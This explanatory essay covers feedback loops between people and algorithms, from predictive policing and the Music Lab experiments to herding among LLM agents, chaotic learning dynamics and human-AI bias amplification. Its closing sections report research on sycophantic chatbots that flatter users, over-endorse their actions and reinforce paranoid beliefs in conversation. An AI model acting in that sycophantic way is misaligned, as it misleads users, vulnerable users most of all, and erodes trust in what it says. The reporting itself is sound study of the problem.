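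Suppose now that a visit uncovers a crime with probability 10% in A and 11% in B. If each district has half the existing records, 52% (11/21) of new records come from B. If B has 90% of the existing records, 90.8% of new ones come from there. B's share of new records is always higher than its share of old ones, and Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer ends up going to B practically every day, even though the districts have nearly the same amount of crime.

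But this runaway can be extremely slow. With these rates, B's records eventually grow in proportion to A's raised to the power 1.1. Starting from one record each, a typical run would need tens of billions of records before B had 90% of them. After 1,000 records, A would still be ahead in about a third of runs, despite having less crime. When crime rates are this close, early records would therefore be a greater risk to a real police department than the eventual runaway.

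Larger differences have quicker effects. Ensign and colleagues simulated police patrols in the two regions of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents, using survey-based estimates of actual drug use. By those estimates, the first region should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them. Each old record had a 1% chance of being removed per day, to imitate software that trains only on recent data, but the results were similar without this removal. Adding residents' reports, with the same weight as crimes discovered by patrols, made the allocation less lopsided but still wrong.

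The correction is to discount discoveries that the patrols made likely. If the police go to A 90% of the time, they should keep only 10% of the crimes they discover there, and 90% of those they discover in B. In general, let x be A's share of the visits and λ the probability that a visit to a district uncovers a crime. The daily probabilities of adding a record are then

for A: x · λ(A) · (1 − x), and for B: (1 − x) · λ(B) · x.

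The factor x(1 − x) appears in both, so new records arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates, regardless of how the police have divided their time. Ensign and colleagues also applied this filter to the data going into PredPol's published model, without changing the model. Over 300 simulated years, the uncorrected allocations varied greatly from run to run, while the corrected ones stayed around the right ratio, with a lot of noise. Pedreschi and colleagues take this case as a sign that small changes to a recommender can make a real difference.

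The filter works only if the department knows how likely it was to visit each district. It also assumes that an hour of patrolling uncovers crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers stop and search more people per hour in one district than in the other, the corrected urn will converge to the rate at which officers discover crime, which could be as biased as the old records. These results all come from models and simulations, and they don't measure how the software affected patrols in any city.

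### Eight copies of the same music market

A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether last year's hit song would be a hit again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by running the same market eight times in parallel.

Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site popular with teenagers. Visitors chose which songs to listen to, rated each one they heard from one to five stars, and could then download it. The site placed a fifth of the visitors in an independent world, where they saw only the names of the songs and bands. It divided the rest among eight influence worlds, which also showed how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

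The two experiments each had about 700 people per influence world and 1,400 in the independent world. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the influence worlds listed them in one column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made the social signal stronger.

A song's market share is its fraction of all the downloads in its world. Salganik and colleagues used its share in the independent world as the measure of its quality, meaning only how much people like it when they can't see what others chose. They then measured two things:

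- *Inequality* is the Gini coefficient, the average difference in market share between two songs, scaled so that 0 means equal shares and values near 1 mean that one song takes almost everything.
- *Unpredictability* is the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of influence worlds and then over all the songs.

The worlds would differ somewhat even without influence. To measure how much, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the independent world in half 1,000 times and compared the halves.

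Both measures were higher in the influence worlds, and both rose further when the list was sorted by popularity. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. Salganik and colleagues suggest that this is why experts fail to pick hits. Even someone who knew everything about the songs and the audience would not know which songs people would download first.

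The counts seem to have worked by directing attention. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Music Lab's visitors may therefore have missed songs they would have liked, just as the viewer might have preferred the documentary about bridges but never saw it on her home page.

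### When does a false start correct itself?

*Herding* means choosing mainly by popularity instead of by expected benefit. It can be reasonable, since a crowded restaurant in an unfamiliar city is some evidence of good food (*Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, 2025). Even when people herd, a bad choice may not stay the most popular.

van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, gives the condition. Suppose A is the worse of two options, in the sense that fewer than half of people would choose it on their own. A can keep its lead permanently only if its popularity reaches a point where

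probability that the next person chooses A ≥ A's share of all choices so far.

In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would choose A on their own, but by chance 95% of the early choosers took it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to the crowd's choices, 55% of them choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. When that group is as large as the first, A's overall share drops to 75%. In the group after that, 45% choose A, and its overall share keeps falling.

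This loop has a gain of 0.5, because half of any deviation from 15% carries over into the next person's choice. The Pólya urn has a gain of 1, with no underlying preference to pull the share back. At gains between 0.5 and 1, an early deviation fades slowly, because newcomers see a running total, which gets harder to move as it grows. If A's share is d points too high after n choices, it is still d/2 points too high after n·2^(1/(1 − g)) choices, where g is the gain. The table applies this formula to 100 early choosers, 95 of whom took A, and ignores random fluctuations.

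| Gain | Next person's probability of choosing A | Total choices before A falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | about 520 |
| 0.8 | 79% | about 6,200 |
| 0.9 | 87% | about 390,000 |
| 1 | 95% | never |

A loop with a gain of 0.9 does correct itself, but few songs, products or news stories get 390,000 chances.

People's responses in experiments are usually well below the lock-in line. In Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity studies, subjects judged which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing other people, who were working for Asch, all give the same wrong answer. Subjects repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one of those people answered correctly. Van de Rijt also cites an online petition experiment in which showing more than a million existing signatures, instead of fewer than 100, raised the probability of signing from 62% to 67%.

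Music Lab's own data also show recovery. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the ranking of songs in each half with their ranking in the independent world. In the first experiment, the correlation rose in all eight worlds, from an average of 0.63 to 0.78. Downloads made without any influence would have given 0.79, so the correction was nearly complete. In the second experiment, which used the sorted list, the average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, against a benchmark of 0.75, and the correlation fell in one of the eight worlds. Van de Rijt describes both results as close to the benchmark, but the second was still 0.09 below it.

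Salganik and colleagues concluded that more participants would probably not have changed their results much, because inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. But they calculated both from cumulative downloads, and measures based on those totals can stay almost flat even when the newest choices have already moved towards the better songs.

In 2008, Salganik and Watts published a harsher test. In two worlds, they waited until the counts had built up and then reversed them, so that the least popular song appeared at the top with the highest count and the most popular at the bottom with the lowest. The swap promoted the worse song in 20 of the 24 pairs that traded places. By van de Rijt's reanalysis, the better song gained ground in every one of those pairs. Among the second half of visitors after the swap, the formerly top song beat the formerly bottom song by 75 downloads to 74 in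 one world and by 99 to 58 in the other. Van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough for the process to finish, with seven choices, each between two pictures, two texts or two pieces of music. The better option ended up ahead in all seven.

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes counteract an early disadvantage. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* (2016) describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues took more than 100,000 comments on a Reddit-like website and gave some of them an artificial first upvote or downvote. Either kind of vote attracted more of the same, but the downvoted comments also attracted enough additional upvotes to cancel the additional downvotes.

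Self-correction has limits. Suppose that being in the lead, by whatever margin, adds 10 percentage points to an option's probability of being chosen. An option that 45% of people would choose on their own is then chosen by 55% once it is ahead, so it tends to stay ahead. An option that only 35% would choose rises to 45% and loses its lead. Large mistakes are therefore easier to correct than small ones, which fits the finding that the best and worst songs at Music Lab had the least varied rankings.

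The more serious limit is that Van de Rijt's argument covers only cases where an unpopular option is as easy to find as a popular one. Van de Rijt names media attention and shelf space as exceptions. A recommender that shows 20 videos out of millions is another exception.

### The same experiment with language models

Language models now often act on other models' output, for example when one model shortlists products and another ranks them. In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated Music Lab with 13 models in place of people (*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, 2026).

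For each model, the experiment used one independent world with 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds with 720 agents each, for a total of 168,480 agents across all models. Each agent was a single run of the model with an invented age, gender, country and musical tastes. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one. Under weak influence, agents also saw how many earlier agents in their world had recommended each song. Under strong influence, the list was also sorted by those counts.

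To measure how far the influence worlds departed from independent judgement, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(i) · log(p(i)/q(i)),

where p(i) is song i's market share in the influence world and q(i) its share in the independent one. D is zero when the two sets of shares are the same. A song that rises from 2% to 20% adds 0.2 × log 10, or about 0.46.

On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as people did under weak influence and about four times as much under strong influence. The gap narrowed mainly because people's divergence rose more steeply than the models' did when the list was sorted. People tend to pick from the top of any list, even one in random order, while most of the models chose almost evenly from all positions. Some of the human effect under strong influence may therefore come from the order of the songs rather than their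 popularity.

More capable models diverged less. Models without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, diverged more than eight times as far. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence. The more capable models in this sample were mostly the ones with a reasoning mode, so the experiment can't show whether capability or reasoning mode helped.

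As in the urn, the first few choices had a large effect. Hashemi and colleagues correlated the market shares among the first 30 agents in each world with the shares among all later agents. The table shows these correlations under strong influence, next to the correlation between each world's overall shares and those in the independent world.

| Population | First 30 with later choices | Influence world with independent world |
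|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.12 |

With Gemma 3 4B, the later agents reproduced the first 30 agents' ranking almost exactly, and that ranking had little to do with what the model chose on its own. GPT-5's first correlation is also high, but partly because its agents agree with one another anyway. The human figure is not quite comparable because the early human shares contain more noise. Thirty visitors to Music Lab made only about 40 downloads between them, while 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations.

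Hashemi and colleagues then applied van de Rijt's test for self-correction. Popularity moved towards independent taste in 15 of the 16 human worlds. In the models' worlds it moved in either direction, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. GPT-5 may have had little to correct, but the models that had drifted far from their own preferences seem to have failed to recover, at least over 720 agents. Hashemi and colleagues don't rule out recovery in a longer run, and a loop with a gain of 0.9 would hardly recover at all within 720 choices.

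When each agent could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. This fits the idea that much of popularity's effect on divergence comes from its influence on which songs are considered at all.

The comparison with people is still rough. Music Lab's visitors heard the songs, whereas the agents only read lyrics, which may give much less reason to prefer one song to another. An agent with no strong preference has less reason to go against the count, so some of the extra herding could come from the use of lyrics alone rather than from the models. Testing this would require people to read the same lyrics under the same conditions, which Hashemi and colleagues say is needed.

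Every world also contained only one model. Its 720 agents had different invented backgrounds but shared the same underlying preferences and tendency to follow the displayed counts. A mixed population might herd less, since a few agents that ignore the counts could reduce conformity, as the single honest voice did in Asch's experiments. It might herd just as much if most of the models respond to popularity in the same way. The agents couldn't argue with one another, and nobody rewarded them for accuracy or for agreeing. The experiment also had no worlds in which people and models chose together, although on a real platform both could add to the same counts.

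## Can a loop with no randomness in it be unpredictable?

Pólya's urn is unpredictable because its draws are random, but some loops are unpredictable without any randomness. Fixed rules and the starting state determine everything these loops do, yet nobody can forecast them for long, because even tiny errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially. When the behaviour of such a loop also stays within bounds, it is called *chaos*.

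### The logistic map and the prediction horizon

The best-known example is the logistic map, which the biologist Robert May popularised in 1976 as a simple model of an animal population:

x(t+1) = 4·x(t)·(1 − x(t)).

Here x is the population as a fraction of the largest possible population. A small population nearly quadruples in one round, while a very large one starves. The table shows three populations that start at almost the same value.

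| Round | Start at 0.2 | Start at 0.200001 | Start at 0.200000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.149 | 0.148 |
| 15 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 0.820 | 0.031 | 0.819 |
| 25 | 0.986 | 0.305 | 0.994 |
| 30 | 0.320 | 0.013 | 0.455 |

The second population starts a millionth above the first, and by round 20 the two no longer resemble each other. The third starts a thousand times closer to the first but stays close to it for only about ten more rounds.

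If we write x as sin²A, each round of the loop x → 4x(1 − x) doubles the angle A, because 4·sin²A·(1 − sin²A) = sin²(2A). Any error in the angle also doubles, so it grows about a millionfold in twenty rounds and a billionfold in thirty.

The simple loop had one constant gain. The gain of the logistic map is the slope of its rule, 4 − 8x, which varies between 4 and −4 as the state moves. The *Lyapunov exponent* λ is the long-run average of the natural logarithm of the gain's size, so a small error grows on average like

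d(t) ≈ e^(λt)·d(0).

For the logistic map, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69, which means a small error doubles each round on average. Chaos requires a positive exponent, but the state must also stay within bounds, so that it keeps returning to the same region without ever settling. The simple loop with a gain of 1.05 has an exponent of about 0.05, but it isn't chaotic because its state grows towards infinity.

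The *prediction horizon* T is the time after which an initial measurement error δ has grown past the largest error Δ that a forecaster can accept. Setting Δ = e^(λT)·δ gives

T = ln(Δ/δ)/λ.

With δ at one millionth and Δ at 1, T is 13.8/0.69, or about 20 rounds. T grows only with the logarithm of precision, so measuring a thousand times more precisely always adds ln(1000)/λ, which is ten rounds here. Doubling the horizon from 20 rounds to 40 takes a millionfold improvement. A slightly wrong rule limits prediction in a similar way, because it adds a small new error every round.

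The population can settle if the 4 in the same map is replaced by a smaller number r. When r is between 1 and 3, it settles at a fixed point, where the gain is 2 − r. At r = 3 that gain reaches −1, the threshold at which the simple loop starts to overshoot forever. As r rises further, the population alternates between two values, then cycles through four, then eight, and from about 3.57 onwards most values of r give chaos. A loop that used to settle can therefore become chaotic just because its response gets stronger.

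### Several models predicting the same outcome

Learning systems can overshoot in the same way. Suppose several companies forecast traffic, and drivers avoid the roads forecast to be congested. Each forecast then helps make all the forecasts wrong. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, analyse a loop of this kind. Each model predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features, and the outcome moves against the predictions. Each model has its own influence on the outcome, and the sum of these influences, L, is called their *collective influence*.

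In every round, each model shifts some weight towards the features that would have reduced its error. The learning rate η sets how far it shifts. The data contain noise, but each model learns from exact averages, so the process itself has no randomness. With two features whose weights add up to 1, a single number p describes a model. If all the models start out identical and learn at the same rate, they stay identical, and the whole system reduces to

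p(t+1) = p(t) / (p(t) + (1 − p(t))·e^(u·(p(t) − v))).

Here v is the fixed point, and u is proportional to η(1 + L). The exponential is greater than 1 when p is above v, which pushes p down, and less than 1 when p is below v, which pushes p up. Near v, each step multiplies p's distance from v by a gain of about 1 − u·v·(1 − v). When u is large, the gain is negative and p overshoots v.

In Piliouras and Yu's simulation, v is 0.7 and u is 20η(1 + L). If the learning rate η is 0.05 and every model has an influence of 1, the gain with eight models is −0.89 and the fixed point is stable. A ninth model lowers the gain to −1.1 and makes the fixed point unstable. With 14 models, the simulated weights are chaotic. Starting from 0.20, p goes to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and it never settles. Learning ten times more slowly would make the fixed point stable for 14 models, but it would become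 unstable again at 95 models.

Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any fixed influences, the models converge if they all learn slowly enough. Under mild technical conditions, this holds for any number of features, even if the models start out different and learn at different rates. Slow learners together descend a single valley-shaped function whose lowest point is the stable state, whereas fast learners overshoot that point. But for any fixed learning rate, however small, a large enough collective influence produces Li–Yorke chaos. A single model with enough influence can produce it too, well outside the range where the single-model theorem guarantees that retraining settles.

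A system has *Li–Yorke chaos* if there is an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two come arbitrarily close to each other again and again, but also keep separating by more than some fixed distance. An uncountable set has too many members to put in a list, even an infinite one, but it can still have zero length. A randomly chosen starting point might therefore have zero probability of being in the set.

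A loop can meet a formal definition of chaos and still be easy to forecast. The logistic map with r = 3.83 has a cycle of three values, and Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous rule on an interval with such a cycle is chaotic in their sense. Yet almost every starting population ends up repeating 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957 forever.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that a typical start leads to chaos, or that errors grow exponentially. Piliouras and Yu write that small perturbations explode exponentially fast, but their support for irregular behaviour from ordinary starts comes from simulations. In those simulations, the behaviour persisted when the models estimated their averages from small samples. The proof also covers only two features and one shared learning rate, and at each of its chaotic starting points all the models are identical, which is an odd assumption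 about competing companies. In the model, higher predictions lower the outcome. This fits traffic forecasts better than the paper's main example of hedge funds predicting a price, because a fund that expects a rise will usually buy and push the price up.

### Learning to play against a learner

Game theorists found chaos among learning players long before anyone applied the idea to prediction models. A game's *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to play each move a third of the time. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) asked whether two players who learn from experience would reach this equilibrium. In their model, each player gradually shifts toward the moves that have been doing better than average.

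When a tie is worth nothing to either player, the frequencies of their moves cycle regularly and every Lyapunov exponent is zero. Sato and colleagues made a tie worth something to one player at the other's expense. They ran the game from several starting points, with the first player choosing rock half the time, paper between 1% and 5% of the time, and scissors otherwise. With a tie worth half a win, the largest exponent was 0.062 when paper started at 1%, so an error grows tenfold in about 37 units of time. At 4% the exponent was 0.012, and tenfold growth takes about 190 units. At 5% it was almost zero and the motion was regular. Regular and chaotic starting points are so close together that an imprecise measurement isn't enough to determine which kind a game has.

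Sato and colleagues also conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos. They reason that a player could extrapolate and exploit any regular pattern in an opponent's learning, and chaos leaves no such pattern.

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) generated random two-player games with 50 possible moves per player, compared with three in rock-paper-scissors. The players favoured moves that had paid off and gradually forgot old results. Play usually settled when one player's gain was nearly the other's loss and memories were short, but usually didn't when the two players' payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. In the chaotic games, a move could be almost certain at one time and then hardly be played for long periods, and payoffs went through quiet spells and sudden bursts, much like prices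 in financial markets.

Economists have fitted the players' learning rule to people's choices in experiments. Galla and Farmer compared the fitted values with their map of stable and chaotic games, and they suggest that real decisions may fall near or inside the chaotic region. This is an extrapolation, because most of those experiments used games with few moves. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) calculated in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that, in games with very many moves, the range of conditions under which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

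### Forecasting the average when nobody can forecast the day

*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) models another game, in which commuters choose between two roads. Each road's delay is proportional to its traffic, and every day drivers shift towards the road that was faster the day before. The share of drivers on the first road then follows exactly the formula for p above. Now v is the equilibrium split, at which both roads are equally slow, and u is proportional to the number of drivers and grows with their learning rate.

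Each driver reacts sensibly, but they all react to the same news. If the equilibrium is an even split, the drivers swing back and forth between the two roads once u exceeds 8, and in heavy traffic nearly all of them change roads every day. If the split is uneven, enough traffic always leads to Li–Yorke chaos.

Even so, Chotibut and colleagues prove that the average share of drivers on the first road, taken over many days, always converges to v. A change of variable shows why. Let z = ln(p/(1 − p)), so that the formula becomes

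z(t+1) = z(t) − u·(p(t) − v).

Adding this up over T days and dividing by uT gives

average of p − v = (z(0) − z(T)) / (uT).

The share p never gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so z stays within fixed limits and the right-hand side shrinks like 1/T. A day with too many drivers on the first road lowers z, and z can't keep falling, so days with too few must offset it. In the chaotic example with v = 0.7 and u = 15, starting from a share of 20%, the average over the first 100 days must lie within about half a percentage point of 70%, although the share on a single day can be anywhere from 30% to over 99%.

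This average doesn't give every statistic a planner might want. Total delay depends on the square of the traffic, so bad days cost more than good days save. Chotibut and colleagues show that the average delay, relative to the equilibrium, is

1 + (variance of p)/(v·(1 − v)).

In this example, the delay over the first eight days after the start is 37% higher than at equilibrium. A planner who calculated the delay from the correct average share would miss all of this extra delay. With an even split and very heavy traffic, the average delay approaches twice the equilibrium level.

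A more general result, Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, explains when such statistics exist. Under fairly broad conditions, the fraction of time a path spends in each region is the same for almost every start, though the order of its visits differs from start to start. In the logistic map, the angle A spreads evenly over the circle in the long run, so x averages 0.5 and is below 0.1 in 20% of rounds. A forecaster can state both figures in advance without knowing whether x will be below 0.1 in round 50.

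Chaos alone doesn't guarantee that every starting point gives the same averages. Chotibut and colleagues find that their road system can have several long-run patterns, and that the average delay then depends on the starting point, although the average share doesn't. They also cite a game with three moves per player in which the averages never converge under the same learning rule. In Pólya's urn, by contrast, the share of each colour settles, but at a different value in each run.

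Averages over a whole population can also hide what happens to its members. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who differ in their habits and in how fast they learn. If everyone learns fast enough and the roads differ, the system is still chaotic, and the average over all drivers and days still converges to v. In an example with two equal groups, one learning three times as fast as the other, each group's own average generally settled away from its equilibrium value. So you can't tell from a forecast of a road's average traffic who will be using the road.

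A total can also be steady because it combines many people's behaviour. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reran a simulated society in which language models supplied some of the opinions. The numbers of agents who agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral varied by less than half a percent between runs. They varied so little because random differences cancelled out across many agents, which is a different effect from averaging one chaotic path over time. The differences don't cancel out when the agents all react to the same signal, as the drivers do.

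### Committees of language models

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) measure sensitivity directly in committees of five language-model agents. Each committee discusses a policy question for 20 rounds and then chooses one of three options. The researchers first removed every source of randomness, until repeated runs produced identical transcripts. They then made 20 versions of each of 12 questions, changing only the wording or formatting and keeping all the facts and options.

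In each round, the researchers recorded the committee's average preference among the options and measured the distance D(t) between the versions. They used the slope of ln D(t) from round 3 to round 20 as a rough counterpart of a Lyapunov exponent. The slope was positive for nearly all the questions, and the rewording often changed the final decision. Decisions were often less fragile when the agents judged independently, so discussion seems to have amplified the differences that the new wording created.

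Shimao and colleagues also ran committees on commercial models accessed over the internet. They repeated the same question at temperature 0, where a model is supposed to always pick its most probable next word, but the runs still differed. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) points to rounding as one possible cause, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and the order of the calculations. For one health-policy question, the slopes were as follows.

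| Committee | Slope per round | Growth of D from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| Same model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no roles | 0.095 | 5 times |
| Different models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

These rates are slow compared with the logistic map, where errors double every round. Growth of five times or less over 17 rounds is also too little to distinguish exponential from linear growth. And because new rounding errors can enter every round, the commercial runs mix amplification with new noise. Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos. Their most useful finding for designers may be that the slope fell for all four questions tested when agents could see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15.

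In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) studied how a single word can redirect a discussion. At each step, a language model scores the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and in these runs it always chose the highest-scoring one. They nudged the model's internal state at chosen steps. When the top two scores were close, 604 of 5,120 trials produced different text within the next ten tokens. When the top score was far ahead, none of 2,560 did. They then followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. All 15 continued in different words, but only four led to a different preference or decision, and three of those four ended in a different final choice.

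Unlike in the logistic map, where even the smallest error persists, a nudge too small to change any token leaves no trace in the shared transcript, so the other agents never receive it. An operator who can reproduce a committee's conditions closely enough will get exactly the same discussion every time, with no limit to how far ahead they can predict it. Rewording the question changes tokens immediately, so it is too large a change to disappear in this way.

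### Telling chaos from noise

Irregular behaviour alone doesn't show whether fixed rules or random shocks produced it. Successive values of the logistic map have a correlation of zero, so a simple statistical test would not distinguish them from noise. Plotting each value against the next shows the rule, because all the points fall on a single curve, whereas random values would scatter across the whole plot.

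The same idea works for systems with a few variables. A forecaster finds past occasions that resembled the present and checks what happened next. If the system is chaotic, these forecasts are good at first and get worse at a steady exponential rate, whereas if each value is pure noise, they are useless from the first step. But the method needs close matches. Matching two independent quantities, each to within a tenth of its range, takes roughly 100 past observations, and matching five takes about 100,000, or 270 years of daily data. Sato and colleagues put the practical limit at around five dimensions, and Galla and Farmer conclude that chaos in many dimensions can be effectively indistinguishable from noise.

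Real social systems have both feedback and randomness. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) notes that chaos remains well defined when noise is present, but leaves open whether experiments could detect it in people's learning. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (2013), Frey and Goldstone had groups play a relative of rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups' choices followed stable cycles instead of settling at an equilibrium. Frey and Goldstone suggest that chaotic patterns may also arise in real economies, but they didn't observe any.

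None of this work shows chaos in a deployed system that combines people and AI. The proofs are about simplified models, the other evidence for chaos comes from simulations, and the language-model committees had no people in them. A platform's years of records are also a poor basis for the matching method, because its developers keep changing the rules that produced them.

A company could run a better test by dividing its users into separate populations, as Music Lab did, and training a separate copy of the same model on each. The copies would drift apart even without a deliberate difference, because the users differ, so the test is how the gap between them grows. If the loop damps disturbances, the gap will level off at a small size. If the loop carries them over unchanged, as with a gain of 1, random shocks will widen the gap roughly with the square root of time. If the loop is chaotic,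 the gap will grow exponentially at first and stop only when the copies are as different as the system allows.

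## How do people's judgements change in the loop?

In most of the models so far, people respond to an AI system in a fixed way. But people also learn from such systems, and they may apply what they have learnt when making judgements on their own. The next system then trains on their changed behaviour.

### A slight bias towards sadness

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments on this question, with 1,401 participants in all. In the best-known experiment, 50 people saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants judged 53% to be more sad. Most of this bias came from the first block of trials, in which they judged 57% to be more sad.

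Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. The network classified 65% of 300 new arrays, again evenly balanced, as "more sad".

The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If labels are random except that 53% of them are "more sad", the faces don't help to predict them, so the best strategy is to answer "more sad" every time. A network trained on such labels did that. When the labels were correct except for a 3% shift towards "more sad", the network's bias was also 3%. The participants' answers were between these extremes, since only 63% were correct.

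A new group of 50 people first judged 150 arrays alone and called about 50% of them "more sad". For each of the next 300 arrays, they gave an initial answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. The share of initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first of six blocks to 61% in the last. The participants had therefore become biased themselves, and weren't just deferring to the network.

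For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people, who studied 100 of the original answers and then judged new arrays alone. These people called 55% of the new arrays more sad, which was not significantly different from the original 53%. Another group then worked with their answers. In two further conditions, the researchers misled participants about whose answers they were seeing.

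| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Switched after a disagreement | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | A person | 17% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | 11% | no significant trend | no significant trend |

The "AI" label made people switch much more often. Both the label and the network's stronger bias made people's own bias grow faster. Participants may have assumed that an AI would be better at the task, in which case learning from it was reasonable.

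An accurate AI had the opposite effect in another experiment, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their own estimates was 13.5 percentage points instead of 15.0. An algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high raised theirs by 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large relative to their starting performance.

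The bias can also come from a commercial product. When Glickman and Sharot prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion for photos of financial managers, 85% of the images showed white men. Participants were asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, and they picked a white man 32% of the time before seeing any of the images and 38% of the time afterwards. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns hardly changed.

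All of these experiments went round the loop at most once. Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain the network on the people it had biased, so the "snowball effect" in their abstract is an extrapolation. In the face experiment, the first group's bias of 3 points led to a bias of 11 points in the final group's last block. That suggests a gain of almost 4 for this one pass, but the gain would have to fall in later rounds because the bias can't exceed 50 points. It would also differ between tasks, because participants took on about three quarters of the network's bias in the face task but a twelfth of the algorithm's bias in the dot task, or about a fifth in a longer version. If people took on a fifth of the bias, each new network would have to exaggerate its users' bias fivefold to keep it from fading.

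### How a chatbot and its user reinforce each other

A conversation can go round the loop dozens of times in an evening. In *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists and AI researchers describe how this repetition could strengthen a false belief. "Folie à deux" is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

The chatbot's contribution starts in training, when developers adjust the model towards answers that human raters prefer. People tend to like agreement, so the model can become *sycophantic*, or too ready to agree with users and flatter them. The model also uses everything said so far in a conversation as input for its next reply. If a user says she suspects her colleagues of excluding her and the chatbot says that is plausible, its next reply builds on both statements. She may give extra weight to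 a reply that fits what she already believes, and may take it for the opinion of a neutral and well-informed friend. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated or who form firm beliefs on little evidence.

They tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations, with one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing users with varying levels of paranoia and another playing the chatbot. Paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more paranoia in the user's next message, with a coefficient of 0.37, and the coefficient in the other direction was 0.45. Their product is 0.17, so the effect of this mutual influence alone would soon fade. For paranoia to keep growing, each side must also retain much of its own earlier level. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and there were no human users, so the simulation can't show how strongly real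 people respond.

A chatbot may also count one piece of evidence several times when the user repeats it. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models reports that were marked as repeating earlier ones. After eight repetitions, the models' confidence had shifted by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to turn 50% into 73%. Training the models further to distinguish repetition from new evidence cut the shift by about 90%.

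### What agreeable AI did to 2,405 people

The best experimental evidence on real users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

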